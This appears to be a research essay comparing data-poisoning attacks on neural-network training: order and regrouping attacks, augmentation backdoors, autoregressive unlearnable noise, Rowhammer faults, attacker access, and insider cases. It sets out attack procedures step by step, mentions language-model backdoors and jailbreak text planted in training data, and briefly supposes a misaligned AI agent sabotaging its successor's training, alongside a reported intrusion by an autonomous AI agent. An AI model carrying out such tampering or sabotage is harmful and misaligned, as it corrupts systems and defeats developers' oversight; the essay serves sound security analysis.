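| Attack | Uses gradients? | Fall in accuracy, small network | Fall in accuracy, ResNet-18 | Time to prepare for ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
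| Label flipping | no | 0.45 points | 0.16 points | none |
| MetaPoison | yes | 1.13 points | 2.05 points | 108 hours |
| Lu and colleagues' attack | yes | 4.29 points | 5.54 points | 162 hours on eight processors |

The fall of 0.16 points from label flipping is small enough to be chance. MetaPoison is at a disadvantage here because it is meant for targeted attacks. The gradient-based attacks did more harm than label flipping while keeping the original labels. The iris attacker overwrote at least 5 per cent of the stored images in every round, and the average F-score fell by less than two points.

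Gradients also give the attacker more choice over the attack's effect. Consistently mislabelling one person's pictures needs no gradients, but it affects all of that person's images. With gradient matching, the attacker can choose a single test image and the label the model should give it, while leaving nearly all the model's other predictions unchanged.

The changes can also be harder to see. Someone looking through the stored data could notice an iris photograph that belongs to another person, or one with a piece of another eye pasted into it, but would more easily miss a shift of 8 or 16 levels in the pixels of a correctly labelled picture. However, the attack did less damage when Bouaziz and colleagues required each poisoned image to stay close to a real one. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes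 the same trade-off for models that predict numbers. The harder each poisoned point is to detect, the less harm it does, so the attacker needs more of them.

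## Which other attacks work during training without the victim's gradients?

Some attacks do considerable damage without the victim's gradients. One controls the order in which the network sees genuine examples, and another tampers with the image augmentation applied during training. A third adds noise generated by a simple rule, but researchers have so far added such noise only before training begins.

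### Why order matters

Each update moves the weights, so the next batch's gradient comes from a slightly different point. Suppose an epoch has N batches with losses L₁ to L_N and starts from the weights θ₁. Shumailov and colleagues write the weights at the end of the epoch as

θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼ∇Lₖ, with k < j in the last sum,

plus smaller terms. All the derivatives are with respect to the weights and taken at θ₁, and Hⱼ is the rate at which batch j's gradient changes with the weights. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches before it, so its value depends on the order.

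For example, suppose the single-weight learner that estimates an average has an estimate of 0, η is 0.1 and the next two numbers are 10 and 0. The estimate goes to 1 and then to 0.9 if the 10 comes first, but stays at 0 and then goes to 1 if the 0 comes first. The first sum contributes 1 in both cases. H is always 1 for this learner and the gradient on the 10 is −10, so the second-order term is 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1 when the 10 comes first and zero otherwise.

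Over a whole epoch the difference can be large. With a hundred 0s and a hundred 10s in random order, the estimate hovers around 5. If all the 0s come first, the same numbers leave the estimate almost exactly at 10 by the end of the epoch.

Random shuffling makes these ordering effects point in different directions, so they mostly cancel, but it doesn't remove them. LeDoux (2026) measured them in *The Order Is The Message*, using networks learning arithmetic with remainders. Even with random shuffling, the part of the gradient that depended on order made up about 85 per cent of the total gradient length in each epoch. Two orderings that stayed the same in every epoch led to 99.5 per cent test accuracy, while random order reached 0.30 per cent on the same data. LeDoux also reports an ordering that prevented learning entirely, but this is weak evidence of harm because the network trained in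 random order had learned so little.

### Sorting examples with a surrogate

Calculating the order-dependent term directly would be expensive, so Shumailov and colleagues sort examples by their loss instead. An example that the network gets badly wrong usually has a large gradient, although Shumailov and colleagues accept that this may not hold for every model. Their black-box attacker proceeds as follows:

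1. In the first epoch, the attacker passes every batch on unchanged, keeps a copy, and trains a small surrogate model on it.
2. Before each later epoch, the attacker runs the recorded examples through the surrogate and notes the loss on each.
3. The attacker sorts them from low to high loss, from high to low, or in one of two patterns that alternate between high and low.
4. The attacker throws away the batches that the victim's program draws and supplies the sorted ones, while continuing to train the surrogate.

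The attacker needs gradients to train the surrogate, but sorts the examples using only the surrogate's losses. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate was LeNet-5, which is much smaller and less accurate than the victim, ResNet-18. The attack still worked about as well as one that used the victim's losses.

Shumailov and colleagues tested two versions of the attack, one that changes the order of intact batches and one that regroups the examples into new batches. The table shows the range of test accuracy across the four ways of sorting, with batches of 32. AGNews is a collection of news texts labeled by topic.

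| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered, same batches every epoch | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Whole batches reordered, new batches every epoch | 89–90% | 72–75% | 90–91% |
| Examples regrouped, same recorded data every epoch | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |
| Examples regrouped, new data draw every epoch | 11–35% | 57–62% | 50–89% |

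The CIFAR-10 accuracies of 26 to 31 per cent understate the damage. Shumailov and colleagues report each network's results from the epoch with the best test loss, which for these runs was the first, when the attacker was still only recording. In almost all later epochs the networks did no better than guessing, at about 10 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues say the same of CIFAR-100, but those networks had training accuracies of 96 per cent or more, which is hard to believe after one epoch.

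### Why regrouping does more harm

Random batches have similar average gradients, so changing their order has a limited effect. If the gradients of single examples have standard deviation σ, the average gradients of random batches of 32 have standard deviation σ/√32, or about 18 per cent of σ. An attacker who sorts the examples before grouping them gets batches that differ almost as much as single examples do.

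Shumailov and colleagues worked this out for a model with one weight, very small steps and normally distributed gradients with a positive mean μ. Putting the largest gradients first is guaranteed to raise the expected order-dependent term if

σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1),

where m and M are the lower and upper limits on the second derivative of the loss. If M is 1.5 times m, σ/μ has to be at least 0.89. Single examples with a ratio of 2 meet this condition easily. Random batches of 32 such examples have a ratio of only 0.35 and don't meet it. The result concerns the size of one term in the update, so it doesn't predict how far accuracy will fall.

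The smaller effect of reordering whole batches may have little to do with order. When the attacker replayed the same batches every epoch, the network also saw the same random crops and rotations, whereas normal training makes new ones each time. The CIFAR-10 networks memorised these images, reaching a training accuracy above 99 per cent compared with 95.5 per cent in normal training, and did worse on images they hadn't seen. When the attacker drew new batches each epoch, which also meant new crops and rotations, nearly all the damage disappeared. Shumailov and colleagues note that both changed. Replaying the recorded images in random order would show how much of the damage came from the order, but their results table doesn't include such a run.

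An attacker who can only reorder the victim's batches would seldom find the same batches in every epoch, because training code usually shuffles the examples before grouping them. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that a search of public code on GitHub found about 10,800 files that shuffle the examples first and 290, or 2.6 per cent, that group them first.

The regrouping result is much larger, but the reported learning rate for the CIFAR-10 networks was 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for Adam, the update rule they used. In the formula above, which describes ordinary updates, the order-dependent term grows with the square of the learning rate. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack needs a sufficiently high learning rate, so it may be weaker against a more typical training run.

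On AGNews, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Regrouping lowered it by 25 to 34 points with three of the four ways of sorting, and by less than 2 points with the fourth. These are single runs, and Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation between runs at up to 15 points for text and 1 to 3 for images.

### One bad epoch

An attacker who controls the order of the training data for one epoch can slow training long afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs and interfered only in the tenth. The most damaging ordering filled each batch with examples of a single class, which requires the labels but no surrogate model. They report that the damage lasted for more than 90 epochs, effectively until the end of the run.

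The lasting drop in accuracy could be small, though. When the attack sorted whole batches from low to high loss in epoch 10, accuracy at epoch 100 was about 3 points below normal. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points, so some of that gap could be chance.

### Backdoors from genuine images

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine, correctly labelled images, but this version requires gradients. The attacker makes a batch of images with the trigger and the wrong label, and computes the batch's gradient with respect to the weights. The attacker then tries 300 random selections of genuine images and supplies the one whose gradient is closest to that batch's. The gradients come from the victim model in the white-box attack and from a surrogate model in the black-box attack.

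They tested this on VGG16 after ten normal epochs on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole image, the best white-box attack made the network give the attacker's label to 91 per cent of triggered images, and the best black-box attack to 68 per cent. Training on images that actually contained the trigger had a success rate of over 99 per cent. The 68 per cent came from the best of three batch sizes, and the other two gave 49 and 56 per cent. Results also varied by about 20 points depending on which class the attacker chose. A trigger of nine white lines worked only 16 to 18 per cent of the time in the black-box setting, not far above the 10 per cent that an untouched network gives by chance.

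### Later work on ordering

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the collapse on CIFAR-10. The closest recent study, *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect with a stronger attacker. Its white-box attacker chose the first 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000. For each choice, it tried every remaining candidate on a copy of the network and kept the one that left the weights of a chosen layer with the lowest sum. This was meant to push that layer's units towards a state in which they output zero and stop learning. The attacker needs the network's gradients because every trial is a real training update.

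After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04 per cent, against 95.93 per cent with normal training. Each figure comes from one run, and choosing 20 images did more harm than choosing 50. When the same researchers instead added 200 artificial images designed with gradients, accuracy in most cases fell to between 86 and 88 per cent, a drop about ten times as large as the one caused by the harmful order.

A simple rule for ordering the data can have a clearer effect on particular groups of people. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) took 50 networks already trained to predict people's incomes and trained each for one more epoch on the same data, reordered so that the last batches contained a chosen ratio of high to low earners among women, or among men. The leftover examples went at the start. This shifted the accuracy for each group considerably, while overall accuracy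 changed little except at extreme ratios. Whoever orders the data needs no surrogate or gradients, but must be able to read the labels and group membership.

The same paper suggests that the most recent batches matter most. Fairness scores from epoch to epoch had an average correlation of 0.94 between networks that started from different weights but saw the data in the same order. The correlation was 0.04 when the networks started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders.

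### Malicious augmentation

An attacker can also tamper with augmentation code, which usually runs every time the program loads an image. Developers often take this code from outside libraries. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Augmentation Backdoors* that a malicious version of this code can plant a backdoor while the stored dataset stays clean.

In their simplest attack, each time an image passes through, the routine has probability p of applying a chosen transformation and changing the label to class 0. If p were 10 per cent, each image would appear altered about 30 times in a run of 300 epochs. The model's exposure to altered images would be 10 per cent, although the stored data would never change.

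A CIFAR-10 network attacked with a 45-degree clockwise rotation as the trigger classified 94.66 per cent of normal images correctly, against 94.43 per cent without the attack, and assigned 100 per cent of rotated images to class 0. Blurring the image worked equally well, and inverting its colours had a 99 per cent success rate. The rule for altering examples uses no model or gradients, and it works because every altered example trains the network to make the same association.

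The changed labels also make this version easier to detect, since anyone who inspects the augmented data can see them. Rance and colleagues therefore tried two other versions that leave the labels unchanged, both of which rely on gradients from another model.

One attack uses a generator, a network that produces new images for training. The attacker trains it so that, when given a picture of the digit 1, it sometimes produces a 0 with a trigger pattern. The new image keeps the label "1", so the victim model learns to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1. The attacker needs gradients to train the generator but none from the victim. In the best MNIST run, the trigger worked 99.65 per cent of the time, but accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.25 to 83.30 per cent, which whoever was training the victim model would probably notice.

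The other attack is similar to the backdoor made from genuine images. It uses AugMix, an ordinary method that blends several transformed copies of an image. The attacker adjusts the blend so that the batch's gradient resembles that of a batch with a real trigger. Because the blending settings are continuous, the attacker can optimise them using a surrogate's gradients, which is more efficient than trying random batches. The trigger worked 95.77 per cent of the time in the best case, and normal accuracy fell by 4.7 points. That success rate is higher than the 91 per cent from choosing genuine images, but the two figures come from different networks. The surrogate in the AugMix test also had the same design as the victim, which a real attacker might not know.

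### Noise made by a rule

An attacker can also ruin a whole dataset with faint noise and no model at all. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, developed such a method for people who want to publish images without letting others train on them. In an autoregressive pattern, each value is a weighted sum of the values before it. The noise is made as follows:

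1. For each class and each colour channel, the attacker draws eight random weights and scales them to add up to 1. If the resulting rule is too similar to an earlier one, the attacker draws again.
2. For each image, the attacker fills the first two rows and columns of an empty grid with random numbers.
3. The attacker slides a 3×3 window across the grid. At each position, the bottom-right value becomes the weighted sum of the other eight.
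4. The attacker cuts off the random rows and columns, scales the pattern to a fixed strength, and adds it to the image. The label stays the same.

Every image gets different noise because the starting numbers are random, but all images in a class share the same rules. On CIFAR-10, a pixel value typically changes by between 4 and 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A row of numbers shows why the pattern is easy to learn. Suppose the rule for one class makes each number the average of the two before it. Starting from 4 and 8, this gives 6, 7 and 6.5. Starting from 2 and 10, it gives 6, 8 and 7. In both rows, if you multiply any three neighbouring numbers by 0.5, 0.5 and −1 and add the results, you get zero. A row made by another rule, such as 4, 8, 12, 16, gives −6, so this calculation separates the two classes.

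Most image networks consist largely of small filters that perform this kind of multiplication and addition across the picture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed that a three-layer network with weights set by hand could sort pure noise into the right classes perfectly. A network in training can pick up the same cue long before it learns to recognize the objects in the images. Once it predicts the labels correctly from the noise, the loss is low and the gradients are small, so it learns little about the images themselves. Normal test images have no such noise, so the network can only guess their labels.

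Adding the noise to every CIFAR-10 training image reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62 to 11.75 per cent. The same ten sets of rules reduced accuracy from 83.65 to 11.65 per cent on STL-10, another set of photographs, and from 96.40 to 6.77 per cent on SVHN, a set of house-number digits. On CIFAR-10, the noise left each of seven network designs with less than 20 per cent accuracy. It also did more damage to ResNet-18 there than two kinds of noise optimised with a surrogate's gradients, which left the network with 17 and 27 per cent accuracy.

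Random noise lowers accuracy more when it is tied to the label. If each image gets its own noise, a network still reaches about 90 per cent accuracy. If all the images in a class get the same noise, ResNet-18 falls to 18 per cent, although VGG-19 still reaches 82 per cent. Autoregressive noise reduces VGG-19 to 12 per cent.

Victims can defend themselves with adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images. This restored accuracy to about 81 per cent, the same as adversarial training achieves on clean data. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) also lists autoregressive noise among the types that noise-suppressing defences can weaken.

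### When some images stay clean

The attack loses most of its effect if even a small part of the data is clean. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained on a mix of altered and clean CIFAR-10 images and, for comparison, on the clean images alone.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy with all the images | Accuracy with only the clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
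| 90% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| 95% | 62.7% | 75.0% |
| 100% | 11.8% | – |

When 5 per cent of the images are clean, accuracy is about 51 points higher than when none are. The network can't use the noise to classify clean images, so it has to learn what they show. The altered images still do some harm, since the victim would get better results by training only on the clean ones.

This would limit an attacker who used the noise between epochs. After nine rounds at α = 20 per cent, about 13 per cent of the stored images would still be intact. Judging by the table, accuracy would be roughly 80 per cent if the attacker had altered the other 87 per cent before training. It might be higher in a between-epoch attack, because the network would also have seen many clean images in the early epochs.

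Other types of noise can remain more effective when mixed with clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a test that added optimised noise to half of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 69.68 per cent after training on all the images and 91.16 per cent after training on only the clean half.

### Would the noise work midway through training?

Nobody seems to have tested autoregressive noise that first appears after training has begun. The nearest evidence comes from *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on altered CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-18 reached 84.10 per cent accuracy with clean images, 82.72 per cent with one kind of optimised noise, and 54.20 per cent with LSP (another kind of noise made by a rule). Replacing more of the trained layers with random ones made the noise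 more effective. A network that already recognises useful features apparently relies less on shortcuts.

The early layers seem to matter most. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that early layers kept fixed after previous training respond mainly to broad shapes in natural images and filter out finer noise. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) describes a remedy based on a similar idea, in which the victim adjusts each layer's learning rate to steer the early layers towards image content.

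A few clean epochs might protect a network much less than training on ImageNet does. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) followed networks that trained on images with autoregressive noise from the start. Test accuracy rose early in training and then dropped to chance. The networks learned useful features in the first epochs, and the noise gradually spoiled those features. Learning real image content early did not protect these networks, though they never saw a clean image.

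Experiments on language models also suggest that earlier clean training can make an attack harder. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor when placed at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end. Spreading the poison evenly through the run worked best. The researchers suspect that clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn, but they have no firm explanation.

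My reading of this evidence would be too uncertain to replace an experiment. A simple experiment would train networks on clean CIFAR-10 images for 1, 10 or 40 epochs, then add the noise to every image and continue training. If accuracy still fell to chance after 10 clean epochs, what the network had already learned would offer little protection against a late attack.

### Strength and assumptions

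The table sets the main CIFAR-10 results beside what each attacker must have.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Other models used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping examples | every batch after the first epoch | a surrogate's losses | accuracy near 10% |
| Backdoor from genuine images, black-box | the contents of about ten batches | a surrogate's gradients | trigger works 68% of the time |
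| Rotation during augmentation | the augmentation code, including labels | none | trigger works 100% of the time |
| Autoregressive noise | every image, before training | none | accuracy of 11.75% |

These attackers do more damage than the one in the iris experiment, but most of them also control more. The regrouping attacker controls all of the network's input after the first epoch. The noise does severe damage only if it covers nearly the whole dataset. The rotation attack is the most efficient of the four, since it needs no model and barely affects normal accuracy, but it requires the victim to run the attacker's code.

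All four attacks also use the labels. The regrouping attacker needs them to calculate losses, the noise follows a different rule for each class, and both backdoors tie a trigger to a chosen label. The iris attacker ignores the labels, which may weaken the attack as much as the lack of gradients does. The rotation result shows that an attacker without gradients can control a network's answers almost perfectly if the altered examples consistently pair one visible feature with one label.

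## What must the attacker have, compared with gradient-based poisoning?

An attacker who tampers with data between epochs needs almost no knowledge and very little computation, but must be able to write to the victim's stored data repeatedly during training. An attacker who prepares poison with gradients beforehand only has to get it into the dataset once, but needs hours or days of computing time and some knowledge of the data and the network.

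Comparisons of attacks often leave out the access an attacker needs. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), who present *FRAME*, a method for scoring the risks to a particular machine-learning system, argue that existing evaluations concentrate on technical success and overlook whether a real attacker could carry out the attack. The table below covers both technical success and feasibility.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Computation | Write access | Data altered | Control over the result |
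|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-epoch tampering, as in the iris attack | how the program stores images; nothing about the network, weights or labels | copying pixels | stored images, up to once per epoch | 5–20% per round, up to 87% in total | slight: lower confidence, few extra mistakes |
| Gradient matching | images, labels and a network design close to the victim's | under four hours on one processor for ImageNet | once, before training | 0.05–1% | high: a chosen answer on one chosen image |
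| Poison recomputed at every update | current weights, the update rule and similar data | a new search at every update | every batch | 1% of each batch | crude but severe: can reduce a network to guessing |
| Choosing examples by simulation | the learning algorithm, the examples so far and a source of genuine ones | thousands of training runs or more | a random share of incoming examples | up to that share | weak: more frequent failure on one target |
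| Regrouping examples | nothing at first; the attacker copies data and labels in epoch 1 | training a small surrogate | every batch after epoch 1 | none | crude but severe |
| Rotation backdoor in augmentation code | how the code handles labels | almost none | the code, once | none in storage | high: a chosen answer to every rotated image |
| Autoregressive noise | the label of every image | almost none | once, before training | nearly all | crude but severe |

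Avoiding gradients doesn't in itself save computation, as the amount needed for simulation shows. The iris attack needs little computation because it follows a fixed rule, which is also why it gives the attacker poor control. Frequent access isn't enough to ruin the network either, since the iris and regrouping attackers both interfere throughout training but only the regrouping attacker ruins it.

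Someone who contributes to a public dataset can't use access in place of knowledge in this way, because their access ends when the victim downloads the data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting advanced AI systems from secret modification, calls poisoning of pretraining data by outsiders a "spray and pray" operation. The attacker can't control whether the poison survives the developer's filters or ends up in the training set.

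A contributor may not need more than that, though. Banerjee and Aarne cite the finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1 used for training. The text let users get around the model's safety restrictions. An outsider who can get such text into the training data has little reason to break into a training system and alter examples between epochs.

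### Where the data sit during training

A training set usually exists in several copies, and different people can change each one. Someone can also alter what the network sees by changing the loading code.

| Place | Who might be able to change it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original storage, such as a shared file server or rented cloud storage | data engineers, labelling contractors with write permission, storage administrators, the cloud provider | until someone restores the data |
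| Local cache, a working copy on the training machine's disk | users with write permission, the machine's administrators | until someone refreshes the copy, which may be after the run |
| Memory | software running with the training program's permissions, the machine's administrators | until the program reloads the data or ends |
| Loading and augmentation code | the project's developers, maintainers of outside libraries | as long as the program uses that version |

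A co-tenant (another customer whose programs run on the same physical machine) normally has no permission to write to any of these, but a hardware fault might still let them disturb the memory.

Al-qudah and colleagues attack the "intermediate data structures" that hold the examples in memory during training, so their attacker doesn't need access to the original files. They argue that developers check their data before training and seldom look at it afterwards, partly because training usually runs on powerful servers with limited physical access. But those limits also keep attackers out. The researchers ran their own injection code on Google Colab Pro, a rented computing service, so they already had the necessary access and didn't test how hard it would be for an attacker to get.

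The size of the dataset affects how long a change in memory can last. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed, so a program can easily keep them in memory for a whole run. With a much larger dataset, the program usually rereads the files from disk every epoch. The attacker would then have to alter the files, because each reread would overwrite any changes made in memory.

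If a program loads a fresh copy from the source at the start of each epoch, it erases any changes made to the temporary copy between epochs. An attacker could instead alter the new copy after each reload, but the changes would no longer accumulate. With α at 20 per cent in nine of ten epochs, exposure would be 18 per cent instead of 55 per cent. Reloading doesn't stop an attacker who can write to the source, because the program then loads the altered images too.

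Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems, and insiders moderately likely. They note that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines and data, and attract less attention than executives. They expect that attackers would need inside access to reach most post-training data, which developers use to refine a language model after its main training. This data is mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less rigorously than text from the public internet.

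Another possible future attacker is an AI agent whose goals differ from its developer's. AI companies already use their models for programming and want to use them for AI research, which could give such an agent many chances to interfere with the training of its successor. Like a human insider, it could have write access without breaking in. It might also have the weights and the code, which would let it use gradients too.

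### Why not change the weights instead?

An attacker who can overwrite training examples might also be able to overwrite the weights or the training code, and do more damage with less effort. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a similar doubt about the ordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues in the blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, asking whether someone who can change the order of the data couldn't also change the data.

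Al-qudah and colleagues cite a study of 19 networks that strengthens the objection. It found that most had at least one weight in which a single flipped bit could cause an accuracy loss of more than 90 per cent. Thousands of altered images did far less harm in the iris experiment. An attacker who can write to the weights also has much more control. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the genuine weights with that model's.

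A reader who answered Gelman quoted Shumailov and colleagues, who write that an attacker could interfere with the order of the data through the operating system, the disk, the sampling software, the storage manager or the loading pipeline. They add that different parties may control these components in large projects. The same reader pointed out that an outside programmer without access to the data might propose a harmless-looking change to the random seed, which determines the shuffling.

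This reply works well for shared storage, where a labelling contractor may have permission to edit images but no account on the machine that trains the network. It works badly for memory, because the program that holds the images also controls the weights. Even if the weights are in the graphics processor's own memory and the images are in ordinary memory, software with the program's permissions can normally change both.

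A second reply is that developers watch the weights and the code more closely than the data. Banerjee and Aarne give this some support. Adding random noise to the weights sharply raises the loss, which stands out against earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and their recorded losses. Setting weights to zero leaves zeros that are easy to find. For these reasons, they rank direct changes to the weights below data poisoning as a threat.

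But the loss also rose in the heavier iris runs, so monitoring it could expose those runs too. An attacker who swaps in a carefully trained model can avoid a jump in the loss, which may be why Banerjee and Aarne worry more about swaps than noise. Closer monitoring of the weights therefore deters clumsy attackers more than skilled ones.

The third reply is that altered images can pass for augmentation, as Al-qudah and colleagues claim. This is the weakest of the three, because augmentation seldom overwrites the stored originals. The reader who defended the ordering attack wrote that modified data leaves obvious traces because anyone can compare it with the original, whereas a changed order is almost impossible to find afterwards. Another reader disagreed that a changed order would be so hard to detect, and expected it to make accuracy vary strangely from batch to batch.

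Altering data in the middle of a run has one advantage over altering weights. If an attacker damages the weights after epoch 3, later updates on clean data tend to repair them, while an altered image affects the network every time the program trains on it. But an attacker with access to the weights could avoid those repairs by waiting until training ends to alter them.

The objection therefore applies to the attacker in the 2023 paper, who works in the training program's memory and could probably do better by changing something else there, but not to someone who can only write to a shared dataset. The second person is the more plausible between-epoch attacker, though the attack would work only if the program rereads the shared files during training. Reloading the data from its source protects against tampering in memory, but it would also let this attacker's changes into training.

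### What hardware faults can change

An attacker can sometimes alter weights without permission to write to them. The best-known method uses Rowhammer, a weakness in ordinary memory chips. Accessing one row of memory cells very frequently can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. The attacker's program accesses only its own memory, but it has to share a memory chip with the victim.

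Most of this research has focused on weights. *DeepNcode* (2024) notes that recent fault attacks on quantized networks, which store their weights as small whole numbers, mostly flip single bits in several stored weights. Tol, Islam and colleagues carried out what they call the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021). They flipped ten of the 2.2 million bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier's weights. The trigger then worked more than 90 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal images stayed around 90 per cent.

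Their attacker has only an ordinary user's permissions and no access to the training data, but knows the network's design and all its weights. The attacker must also find out beforehand which memory cells will flip. The backdoor disappears when the program unloads the model from memory, because the copy on disk is unchanged.

The results also depend heavily on the hardware. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that even identical chips from one manufacturer have different weak cells, and that hammering also flips unintended bits. They designed each backdoor around one chip's measured faults. On three chips, the trigger worked close to 90 per cent of the time and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83 per cent. This attacker too has to know the weights, although *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers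 who don't.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable demonstration on training data. Tol and colleagues and Roy and colleagues both attack models that are already trained. Breier and colleagues proposed hardware faults during training, but these disturb the network's computation and don't change the training examples.

Published measurements suggest that Rowhammer would be poorly suited to the iris attack. In a block of memory that Tol and colleagues tested, about 0.036 per cent of the cells could flip. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits, so an attacker could change about nine of them on average. Replacing the image with another photograph means changing thousands. A few flipped bits can ruin a network if they are in the right weights, but in an image they change only a few pixel values. A co-tenant is therefore unlikely to be able to poison data this way between epochs, at least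 for now.

### How often training returns to the data

A run of T epochs has T − 1 gaps in which tampering can affect the model. The table applies the earlier exposure formula to an attacker who tampers in every gap and whose changes persist.

| Epochs | Gaps | Exposure at α = 5% | Exposure at α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 9 | 20% | 55% |
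| 40 | 39 | 56% | 88% |
| 300 | 299 | 93% | 98% |

Developers often train large language models on most of the pretraining text only once, although they may repeat some smaller, high-quality sources. Text that is used once gives an attacker no gap between epochs in which to change it. An attacker with access to the storage could still alter files that the training program hasn't read yet, but this is ordinary poisoning, except that it can happen after training starts. Each altered passage would affect the model only once, so its effect wouldn't build up over repeated epochs.

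Fine-tuning gives the attacker a limited opportunity, because developers use much less data for it and often train on that data for a few epochs. In a three-epoch run, an attacker who altered 20 per cent of the examples in each gap between epochs would reach 19 per cent exposure, slightly less than by altering 20 per cent once before training. Tampering between epochs would then make sense only for someone who couldn't reach the data earlier, or who wanted the dataset to pass an inspection before training began.

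Vision training gives an attacker far more opportunities because it runs for more epochs. The iris networks trained for only ten epochs. In their study of targeted attacks, Xu and colleagues trained the clean networks for 40, and an augmentation backdoor could act on every image in each of 300. In a 300-epoch run, an attacker who altered only 1 per cent of the images in each gap between epochs would reach about 68 per cent exposure, provided that nobody restored the originals.

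Federated learning also reuses the same data, and the attacker may not have to break in. Participants keep their own data through many rounds of training, so a malicious one can rewrite its own examples at any time, though not anyone else's. The server normally sends participants the current weights, so the malicious one can also compute gradients. It could even alter the gradients it sends back, as Pang and colleagues did in their simulation. A participant with these options has little reason to use a gradient-free attack.

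Services that learn from their users give outsiders another kind of repeated access. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who get a chatbot to produce biased answers and then give those answers a "thumbs up", gradually shifting the model's behaviour. These attackers add new data each round but never change the data the company has already stored.

### Real cases of interference

The best-documented dispute about a sabotaged training run involves an insider. In October 2024, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million) and accused the intern of tampering with code, according to the South China Morning Post. ByteDance denied rumours that the interference had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars.

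A court found that the former intern, Tian Keyu, had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Tian says he stopped or froze another intern's tasks about five times in roughly ten days because that intern was taking computing resources from others. He denies poisoning any model.

In October 2026, former colleagues published a much more serious account. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March 2024 until the end of July. They say Tian added noise to the weights of a text encoder, a model that turns written descriptions into numbers for another network to use. They also accuse him of changing the update rule so that training raised the loss, and of making the shuffling depend on the current time so that nobody could reproduce the failures. These are one side's claims. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇*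 (2026) reported that, by mid-October, Tian had not publicly answered the detailed allegations and the appeal was undecided.

The alleged change to the text encoder comes closest to data tampering. The project precomputed its text features and kept them on a server the whole group shared, so a damaged encoder could have corrupted the stored training inputs. The colleagues say that training recovered only after the project's author downloaded the encoder's weights again from their public source, according to ifeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026). If their account is true, it supports the objection about weights, because an insider with access to shared files changed weights and code rather than individual examples.

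In another insider case, an engineer who worked on algorithms in a company's AI short-drama department was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system. The engineer also has to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

Outsiders can also reach the systems that handle training data. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, discovered an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset in the data-processing pipeline. It spread to several internal clusters over a weekend and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered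 public models or datasets.

That intrusion makes it more plausible that an outsider could gain an insider's access, but the attacker would need to take further steps to alter data repeatedly during a training run. There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of anyone altering stored training examples between epochs outside an experiment.

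## How can tampering between epochs be detected or prevented?

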